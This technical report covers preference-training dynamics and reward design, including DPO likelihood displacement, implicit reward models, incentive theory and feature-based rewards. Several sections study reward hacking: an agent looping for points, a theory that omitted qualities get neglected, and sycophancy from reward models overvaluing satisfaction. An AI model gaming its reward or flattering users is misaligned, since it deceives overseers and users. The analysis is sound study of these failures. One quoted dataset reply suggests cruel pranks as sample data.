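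This is an example of *likelihood displacement*. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven works that reported it.

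### The same rule in a neural network

A neural network's parameters affect its outputs in a much more complicated way. For a small enough step, however, the rule still holds if we replace ψ(y) − μ with the gradient of log π(y | x) with respect to all the parameters. A step that raises the probability of answer y to prompt x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to prompt x′ by approximately

η ∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x)

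Inner products of gradients like this one form the *neural tangent kernel*. The formula also applies when the two prompts are different.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the change into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which determines the direction and strength of the update. The second is the kernel, calculated on the model's scores before they become probabilities, which determines how much of the update carries over to the other example. The third subtracts the policy's average, as with μ above. They give the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it to label an image as a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike.

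Ren and Sutherland then trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many answers that were not training targets. The first method was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of the preferred answers. Early on, this also raised the probability of rephrased versions of those answers, and even of the rejected answers. As the models came closer to the target, training raised the probability of similar answers less, and they began to lose probability to the preferred ones. The same words in random order lost probability from the start, as one would expect for text so unlike the original.

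The models also kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the preferred answer to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may cause some hallucinations, in which a model takes facts or phrases from an unrelated answer. This is plausible, but a rise in the probability of a whole wrong answer is only indirect evidence that models take parts of unrelated answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula to analyse over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, but applies it only to the first token of the answer.

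### Displacement in language models

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even with a small, clean dataset. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

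| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
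| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to tokens like lower-case "yes". The shift was harmful when the two tokens being compared had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

The last layer of a language model helps to explain this. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, called the hidden embedding, and gives each possible next token z a probability proportional to exp(W_z · h), where W_z is that token's own list of numbers. If training changes h, this is a log-linear policy with θ = h and ψ(z) = W_z. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens have in common, which may include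 most of their negative meaning, and any token z whose W_z points in the direction of the remaining difference gains probability. Real training changes both h and the W's, but if it changed only the W's, each token would have its own parameters, and Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability could then never fall.

The same thing can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both or neither refused, a reward model chose between them. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar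 drops on held-out requests. The training had no competing objective, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drops.

The invented example about length also has a real counterpart. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model new knowledge from pairs of answers, where the preferred answers followed a short template and the rejected ones were long and often correct. The model's answers shrank from 28 words to 15 under ordinary DPO, and to 2 words, just the bare answer, under three variants of DPO. Training the model away from the long answers had also made it less likely to give reasons.

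Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful. DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, which suggests that the displaced probability usually goes to acceptable answers. Displacement is riskier in mathematics because few answers are correct, and several earlier studies found that DPO made models worse at it.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland found that DPO lowered the probability of nearly every answer they tracked, including the preferred answers and their rephrasings. The exception was the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during SFT.

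They attribute this to a *squeezing effect*. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, each token has its own parameters, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers that token's score by 0.95 and raises each other token's score by its current probability, so the top token's score rises by 0.8 but the second token's by only 0.1. The new probabilities are about 91%, 6%, 3% and 1%. The two middle tokens lose almost half their probability even though training did not target them. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common when the answers in the dataset come from people or other models. It could explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after too much DPO.

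Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. DPO pushes the preferred token up while pushing the dispreferred one down. If each token has its own parameters, the upward push exactly cancels the increases in the other scores, so the preferred token's probability cannot fall. Their proof is for one-token answers with a fixed hidden embedding, where both pushes act on the same distribution. In longer answers, the pushes act after different preceding words once the two texts diverge, so squeezing may still contribute.

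*ECHO* (2026) combines parts of both explanations. It traces the collapse of a model's text after preference training to a single vector that training gradually adds to the hidden states. This vector raises their inner product with one token, which fits the log-linear model with θ = h.

### Attempts to prevent displacement

The inner-product rule suggests a way to find harmful pairs before training. In a log-linear policy, a step that prefers A to B lowers A if

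(ψ(A) − μ) · (ψ(B) − μ) > |ψ(A) − μ|²

This is the case when B shares A's distinctive features and has them to a greater degree. Razin and colleagues derive a score of the same form for longer answers. Adding up the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred answer gives a vector s⁺, and doing the same for the rejected answer gives s⁻. The *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, is

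s⁺ · s⁻ − |s⁺|²

To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with different scores for each group. The preferred answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses. Pairs with a longer rejected answer often scored high, because the hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have positive inner products, and a longer answer adds more of them to the score. They therefore used a length-corrected version of the score for filtering.

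In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. The method therefore had to discard at least 85% of the data, which may be impractical when good pairs are expensive.

A simpler remedy is to add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. This also stopped refusals from falling, but increased them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of preferred answers hardly fell in DPO training with such a term, but there was no run without the term for comparison.

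Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before starting DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely at first, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, though both figures were lower after six epochs.

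Other remedies change the DPO objective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't constrain the total probability of a pair, because log Z cancels. In its example, three answers start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training on the first two can lower both and raise the third. Encouraging the policy to preserve the pair's total probability lets it learn the preference with less effect on the third answer. *ACPO* (2026) describes a method for models that process images and text, which mostly lowers the probability of the rejected answer and keeps that of the preferred one fairly steady. With ordinary DPO, the preferred answer's implicit reward, the scaled log(π/π₀) in the DPO formula, rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. The preferred answer had lost part of its earlier gain but was still more likely than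 under the reference model, since its implicit reward was positive.

With the remedy in *Style-Debiased DPO*, the model at its best recalled the relevant article and gave its reasons in about 200 words, and it correctly answered questions that the other versions got wrong. But with more training, the average answer grew to 382 words, and some answers repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit.

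Reinforcement learning can have a similar problem. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and lowers the probability of the worse ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that correct answers often gained very little probability or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the problem, in models that use search tools, to wrong answers to which the model gave low probability and wrong answers whose embeddings resemble those of correct ones. One remedy is to avoid penalising tokens in a wrong answer when doing so would make correct answers less likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, reports that this improved the average score of several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics benchmarks.

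### Why similar reward models generalise differently

Inner products also help explain how reward models score answers outside their training data. An *explicit* reward model computes u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is a language model's hidden embedding of the prompt and answer, and u is a learned list of weights called a *linear head*. The reward is therefore linear in h(x, y), but not necessarily in measurable properties such as correctness. An *implicit* reward model uses (1/β) · log(π/π₀) as the reward, as DPO does. Developers can train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

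Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training pair changes the reward of a new answer when the hidden embeddings stay fixed. In the explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

In a linear reward model, training should raise the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer if the two have similar embeddings. In an implicit reward model, which computes reward from the language model's token probabilities, the change also depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of its synonyms, so a paraphrase may lose reward. When answers are one token long, training the implicit model cannot change the difference in reward between two tokens that were not in the training data.

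One experiment trained explicit and implicit reward models on four handwritten answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree. Both kinds of model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit models the opposite preference for the new wording.

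The difference was smaller on ordinary data. The next table gives the average accuracy of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new wording came from paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and from a second mathematics dataset for the mathematics data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
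| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Sensitivity to exact wording explains most of the table better than the idea that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested that idea on a graph puzzle in which finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model, although it could not produce any correct solutions. Sensitivity to wording does not explain why implicit models trained on chat were ten percentage points more accurate on mathematics and code.

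## Which combinations of features a reward can produce

Developers usually know what behaviour they want and have to find a reward that produces it. For small changes, the average features change by βΣw, so to change them by δ, we set w = Σ⁻¹δ/β. This works for any δ if Σ has an inverse, which it does unless some combination of the features never varies among answers to the same prompt. A developer who accepts the required KL divergence can therefore get nearly any combination of features, provided that the reward can weight each feature separately and no feature is near its limit. Economists have studied what happens without these assumptions, mostly for employees and students.

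### Substitutes and complements

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks. A bonus for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. If a school pays teachers for test results, they may therefore teach less of what isn't tested.

In a simple version of the model, the vector t lists how much effort the employee adds to each task, compared with what they would do without a bonus. The employer pays b · t. The change in effort costs the employee ½ tᵀKt, where K is a symmetric matrix and tᵀ is t written as a row. The employee maximises

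b · t − ½ tᵀKt

A little more effort on task i earns b_i and costs (Kt)_i per unit of effort. At the best choice of t, the two rates are equal for every task, so Kt = b and t = K⁻¹b.

Suppose there are two tasks, K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], and the bonus is only for the first task, so b = (1, 0). Then t ≈ (1.33, −0.67), so the employee does less of the second task than they would with no bonus. The 0.5 makes the tasks *substitutes*, meaning that effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. If it were −0.5, the tasks would be *complements*. Effort on one would make further effort on the other easier, and the same bonus would give t ≈ (1.33, 0.67).

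With more than two tasks, rewarding one can raise another even if the two are substitutes. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 are weak substitutes, with an entry of 0.1 in K, and both are stronger substitutes for task 3, with entries of 0.5. A bonus of 1 for task 1 gives t ≈ (1.39, 0.28, −0.83). The employee cuts back so much on task 3 that task 2 becomes easier overall.

### The KL penalty as a cost of effort

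For a language model, the KL penalty corresponds to the employee's cost of effort. The following derivation is this report's own, not Holmström and Milgrom's.

Suppose the features of the base policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ, and training shifts the mean to m + δ without changing Σ. At feature values φ, the logarithm of the new density divided by the old one is

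δᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − m) − ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity under the new policy. There φ − m averages δ, so the divergence is ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. (Answers with identical features get the same reward, so the ideal policy keeps their relative probabilities and they add nothing to the divergence.) Leaving out the constant w · m, training maximises

w · δ − (1/β) · ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

This is the employee's problem with b = w, t = δ and K = Σ⁻¹/β, so the solution, K⁻¹b, is βΣw, as before. Considering only shifts of the mean doesn't change the solution, because the exact KL-penalised policy for a linear reward and normal features only shifts the mean.

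When there are only two features, they are substitutes if their correlation in the base policy is negative and complements if it is positive. In the invented example with correctness, agreement and length, the entry of Σ⁻¹ for correctness and agreement is about +0.38, so these two are substitutes. Raising both by one standard deviation, with length unchanged, requires a KL divergence of about 1.53, compared with 0.77 for raising correctness and lowering agreement by the same amounts. Raising both requires more because the base policy seldom gives answers that are both more correct and more agreeable than average.

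The normal distribution gives every combination of features some probability, so a strong enough reward can produce any of them. Real features have limits, and a model may never give answers with certain combinations. No reward can produce those combinations by reweighting the base policy's answers.

### When a weighted sum is as good as any other reward

A designer also faces limits when the reward depends only on indirect measurements. A teacher who wants students to learn can only grade their work, and students can raise their grades by cheating. This is the standard example in the model of Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*

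In the model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, with x_j going to action j. The evaluator sees only the features

F_i = f_i(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + α_mᵢx_m)

The number α_ji is how much a unit of action j contributes to feature i, and it is never negative. The function f_i is increasing, with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator chooses a reward that depends on the features, and the person divides their effort to maximise it.

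Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework. A unit of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and a unit of copying adds 3 points to the homework only. If the grade depends only on the test, students will cheat. If the test and homework count equally, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Students will then study. Studying is best whenever the test has between a third and two thirds of the weight.

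Now suppose studying adds only 1 point to each score. A student can replace a unit of studying with a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying. Both scores stay the same, and the student has a third of a unit of effort left to raise them further. No choice of weights will make the student study, and neither will a more complicated grading scheme, as long as higher scores earn better grades.

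Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds in general for *monotone* rewards. A reward is monotone if raising a feature never lowers it and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it. If any monotone reward makes a division of effort optimal, then so does some linear reward with non-negative weights. For every other division of the budget that uses only the same actions, there is also such a linear reward. Whether a suitable reward exists depends only on the α's, but the right weights also depend on the budget and the functions f_i.

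A linear programme can test whether any monotone reward can make people choose a given action. It finds the least total effort needed to produce at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on that action. If the answer is less than one unit, no monotone reward can make people choose the action. Otherwise, the solution to the programme's dual gives the weights for a linear reward that can.

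This is a strong argument for weighted sums, but it covers only monotone rewards. A reward for answers of about 100 words is not monotone in length, since it falls when answers get too long. Under the theorem, a division of effort also counts as a success if it is only tied for best. With constant returns, for example, the right weights may leave a student indifferent between two kinds of work, with no incentive to do both rather than just one. The evaluator also has to know how much each action contributes to each feature, which developers of language models rarely know.

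### Coarse features in language models

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The actions become dimensions of the output, such as how much of a reading list covers each topic. The reward represents what a prompt asks for and depends on features that are coarser than the output dimensions. A budget limits the total size of the output vector and represents the computation the model may use for its answer. The paper also adds capability constraints, for example that a model cannot produce more of one dimension than of two others combined.

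An output is *elicitable* if some monotone reward and some budget make it optimal for the model. The theory has no base policy or KL penalty, so the model always produces the optimal output. A KL-penalised policy approaches this behaviour as β grows, provided the base policy gives that output some probability. At moderate β, the policy still produces other outputs some of the time.

Their main example has three output dimensions and two features, with the matrix

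α(q) = [[1, 0, q], [0, 1, q]]

The first feature depends on x₁ + qx₃ and the second on x₂ + qx₃, where q is how much dimension 3 contributes to each.

Suppose the designer wants an equal mix of dimensions 1 and 2, x = (½, ½, 0). This uses the whole budget of 1, and both sums equal ½. The model can get the same sums from dimension 3 alone by setting x₃ = 1/(2q). If q is more than ½, this takes less than the whole budget, and the model can use the rest to raise both features. At q = 0.6, x₃ only needs to be about 0.83, which leaves about 0.17. So no monotone reward elicits the equal mix once q exceeds ½. The same replacement works for any output that contains some of both dimensions 1 and 2.

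The next table applies this reasoning to other outputs, with no capability constraints.

| q | Only dimension 1 | Dimensions 1 and 2 | Only dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Elicitable | Elicitable | Not elicitable |
| Between ½ and 1 | Elicitable | Not elicitable | Elicitable |
| Above 1 | Not elicitable | Not elicitable | Elicitable |

Averaging two good rewards can therefore give a bad one. When q = 0.6 and returns are constant, rewarding only the first feature gives dimension 1, and rewarding only the second gives dimension 2. Suppose the designer wants some of each and averages the two rewards. A unit of dimension 1 or 2 then earns 0.5, but a unit of dimension 3 earns 0.6, so the model produces only dimension 3. Kleinberg and Raghavan found such cases in their own model. They also showed that the best achievable division of effort can be computationally hard to find when many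 actions are acceptable.

### Combining several outputs

A developer who can't get an output with one prompt may be able to get it by combining the outputs of several. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan consider adding outputs together, which is like merging lists, and taking the smaller value in each dimension, which is like keeping only what two lists share. They identify three ways that combining outputs can help.

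*Support expansion* means that the combined output has dimensions that an original output lacks. At q = 0.6, one reward elicits (1, 0, 0) and another elicits (0, 1, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), is the equal mix that no single reward elicits.

*Feasibility expansion* means that the combined output is one the model could not have produced alone. Let q = 2, and suppose that dimensions 1 and 2 are faults, dimension 3 is good content, and the model cannot produce more good content than faults (x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂). The model can produce (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which have different faults. Keeping only what they share leaves (0, 0, 1), which is good content without faults. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan compare such constraints to the finding that models that refuse more toxic requests also tend to refuse more safe ones.

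*Binding-set contraction* means that a constraint that limited the original outputs doesn't limit the combined one. Let q = 0.2, and suppose the model can't produce more faults than good content, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃. The model can now produce (0, 0, 1), but good content contributes so little to the features that the model always adds as many faults as it can. Rewards can elicit (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which again combine to give their shared part, (0, 0, 1).

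If a combination does none of these things, it cannot produce an otherwise unobtainable output, whatever features the designer uses. Feasibility expansion always helps for some choice of features, but the other two may not help for any. For example, without capability constraints, combining (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1) adds a dimension to each original, but any features that make the originals elicitable also make the combination elicitable.

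If a model has no capability constraints, adding outputs can still help it, but keeping only what the outputs share never does. Best-of-N selection returns one of the outputs unchanged, so in this theory it never produces anything that could not already be elicited.

### The reading-list experiment

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tested the three mechanisms by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of academic papers. Each prompt named broad topics to include or exclude, joined by "and" or "or". The same model then judged from each title which of several topics the paper belonged to. These topics were often narrower than the ones in the prompts. For each combined list, they searched all the allowed prompts for the one whose output came closest to that list, averaging 30 trials per prompt. The table shows the share of papers on each topic. The shares need not add up to 1, because a paper can belong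 to several topics or none.

| Mechanism | Topics, in order | Combined list | Closest single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support expansion | Complexity theory, macroeconomics, mechanism design | 0.43, 0.47, 0.04 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.07 |
| Feasibility expansion | Blockchain, cryptography, distributed systems | 0.67, 0.00, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.00, 0.39 |
| Binding-set contraction | Deep learning, older language methods, older vision methods, multimodal methods, statistical learning | 0.87, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 |

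In the support expansion test, prompts could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". Prompting for computer science theory produced mostly complexity theory, and prompting for economics produced mostly macroeconomics. Merging the lists gave a good balance, but the single prompt that came closest to that balance produced no macroeconomics. The gap was large, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.02 for the total difference across the three topics.

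The other two gaps are smaller but probably real, with intervals of 0.07 to 0.39 for feasibility expansion and 0.07 to 0.35 for binding-set contraction. For example, distributed systems made up between 0.19 and 0.25 of the combined blockchain list, but between 0.33 and 0.46 of the list from the closest prompt.

These results depend on which prompts were allowed. When the prompt could ask for complexity theory or macroeconomics by name, a single prompt gave 0.52 and 0.51 without any need to merge lists. Prompts with narrower topics also raised deep learning to 0.96 and nearly eliminated the other topics in the binding-set test. The experiment shows that merging lists can make up for vague instructions, but the experimenters chose how vague to make them. In the blockchain test, the prompts already used the narrow topics, so the gap is better evidence of a limit in the model. Even there, a free-form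 prompt might have done better than a list of topics. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan report support for all three mechanisms in almost all of their further tests, which included GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, other temperatures and mixtures of models.

### Features that the reward leaves out

So far every output dimension has contributed to some feature, but a reward may also leave out something important. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to contracts, which almost never cover every situation. People fail to think of some circumstances and consider others too unlikely to be worth drafting a clause for. Some terms are useless because no court could verify whether they were met. Reward designers have similar difficulties, since some qualities are too hard to measure or to teach with known methods. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring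 points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets for points without finishing the race.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to features left out of the reward if optimisation continues indefinitely. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint limits how high they can all be together. The reward depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The system keeps changing the world so that the reward either approaches its maximum or grows without limit.

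If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. That would raise the reward, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100, and no attribute can go below zero. At an invented starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), the total value is 16. As the system raises the two rewarded attributes together and lowers the others, the total value first rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). It then falls to about 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which is worse than the start, even though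 the reward keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, if pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, then any incomplete reward eventually leads to an arbitrarily bad outcome. This also requires that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Such cases typically have diminishing returns to each attribute.

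Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on the rewarded and omitted attributes competing for the same resources, but a model in training may be far from any resource limit. In the earlier experiments on mathematics problems, rewarding only accuracy also raised clarity. The theorem also describes what happens after unlimited optimisation, but a KL penalty normally stops training well before that.

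One proposed remedy is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes. In the linear picture, a developer can choose weights that keep those features constant, but only if someone has thought of the features and can measure them. The other proposed remedy is to revise the reward often, so that it always covers the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use. On the invented path, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designers should stop rewarding only those two. Revising the reward works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and never lowers an omitted attribute without using the resources to raise a rewarded one.

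### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multi-task model to AI systems. They claim that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method.

Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. Write v_i for how much the designer truly values dimension i, and w_i for how much the reward pays for it. The agent behaves as if dimension i had the weight

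λw_i + (1 − λ)v_i

if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)v_i if not. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent's behaviour follows the reward instead of the designer's values. Relative to its true value, an omitted dimension always gets the lowest weight.

Suppose two dimensions have equal value, v = 1. The reward gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, λ is ½, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent's resulting weights are 1 and ½. Effort is therefore proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent puts 80% of its effort into the first dimension and 20% into the second. Total quality is about 5% lower than with an equal split, which would be best.

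The proof that omitted dimensions never get more effort than they should is valid under these assumptions, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each kind of effort improves only one dimension. In the classroom example, studying raises both test and homework scores, so if cheating were impossible, a grade based only on the test would improve the homework too. Wang and Huang accept that such connections reduce under-investment in the omitted dimensions, but maintain that some remains unless the connection is perfect.

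Some of their other claims go beyond what they prove. They define a *distortion index* as the agent's weight on a dimension divided by its true value, and say that an evaluated dimension gets too much effort whenever the index is above 1. This is not always true. The dimensions share one budget, so whether one gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Suppose three dimensions each have a true value of 1, the reward pays 1.2 for the first, 5 for the second and nothing for the third, and λ is again ½. The agent's weights are then 1.1, 3 and 0.5. The first dimension has an index of 1.1, but with square-root returns it gets only 12% of the effort instead of the ideal third.

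They also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair may interact in ways that need checking. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. But the distortion need not grow. In the square-root example, the loss of quality falls from about 5% to 0.5% when the evaluation covers one of a hundred equally valuable dimensions instead of one of two, because rewarding one dimension takes away only a small share of the effort spent on the other ninety-nine.

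A single overall score can reward any number of features, because it can be a weighted sum of them. Wang and Huang also suggest that a reward model with such a score covers only one dimension, but in their own model an omitted dimension is one to which the reward gives no weight, however many scores the evaluator reports.

The paper contains no experiments. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy by supposing that reward models give too much weight to user satisfaction relative to accuracy, which fits the known pattern but does not test their theory. They propose testing it by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. Under their theory, these qualities should get worse as the number of tools increases.

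## Where the features come from and whether they measure what they claim

The calculations so far have taken the feature values φ(x, y) as given. To apply them to a real model, a developer needs a way to turn each answer into numbers. These can be word counts from a program, ratings from people or language models, or a reward model's internal activations. These features differ in how easy they are to interpret, how much they capture of what people care about, and how often they are wrong.

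### Properties that a program can compute

Length is the simplest feature to measure, since a program only has to count words or characters. Other properties need a small classifier. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used four features: a response's length, its toxicity score, whether it refuses the request, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. They added these features to ten language models and trained the models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of about 169,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. The table shows how often the best of the ten models gave the preferred reply the higher score.

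| Features added to the text | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Refusal | 74% |
| Length | 75% |
| Similarity to the prompt | 77% |
| Toxicity | 78% |
| All four | 83% |

The separate gains add up to 16 percentage points, but the four features together gain only 11, so they partly duplicate each other. The gain from length is surprisingly large. Preferred replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and in most pairs the two are nearly equal in length, so a single weight on length should help very little. However, Oprea and Bâra's reward also multiplies the features by the model's internal representation of the text, which lets the effect of length depend on the reply's content. The table therefore doesn't show how well a plain weighted sum of the features would do.

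A program can also measure something other than what the feature's name suggests. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. In one reply, the assistant says it doubts it can do exactly this, then suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. A rule that searches for common refusal phrases could count this as a refusal, even though the assistant does what the user asked. The preferred reply suggests tricking someone gullible into handing over a wallet or phone. It contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier may give it a low score.

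### Attributes that people or models score

Developers collect ratings of correctness and helpfulness because no short program can measure them. For the HelpSteer dataset, 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can then train a reward model to predict such ratings for new responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, for example, has a linear layer that converts the network's final representation of a response into five scores, one for each HelpSteer attribute.

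Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, extended this to 19 attributes from eight datasets with a model called ArmoRM. They froze the parameters of an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B and used ordinary linear regression to fit 19 linear functions, or *heads*, of its hidden embedding h(x, y). Each head predicts the ratings from one dataset, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Five heads predict the HelpSteer ratings, five predict GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset, and five are about computer code. One predicts whether a response counts as safe in the BeaverTails dataset, and the other three predict scores from smaller or more general collections.

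Wang and colleagues kept two heads called "helpfulness" because different judges had followed different instructions. One head estimates how helpful HelpSteer's annotators would find a response, and the other estimates how helpful GPT-4 would find it, so neither measures helpfulness independently of a judge.

ArmoRM's reward is a weighted sum of the 19 scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, it scored 89.0 out of 100. The reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of the improvement was on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). So a reward model can use named attributes without becoming less accurate. But ArmoRM also learned from additional data, so we can't tell how much the attributes helped.

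### Rubric criteria with points

For the question about Sydney, a rubric might give 3 points for naming Canberra, 1 point for politely telling the user they are mistaken, and −1 point for exceeding 50 words. A grader, often a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The grader's decisions are the features, and the points are the weights.

A rubric written for a single prompt can be very specific. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a grader with such a rubric only has to look for the word "Canberra", while a rater scoring "correctness" has to know the answer. But the features then mean something different for every prompt, so a developer has to estimate the feature covariance matrix separately for each rubric.

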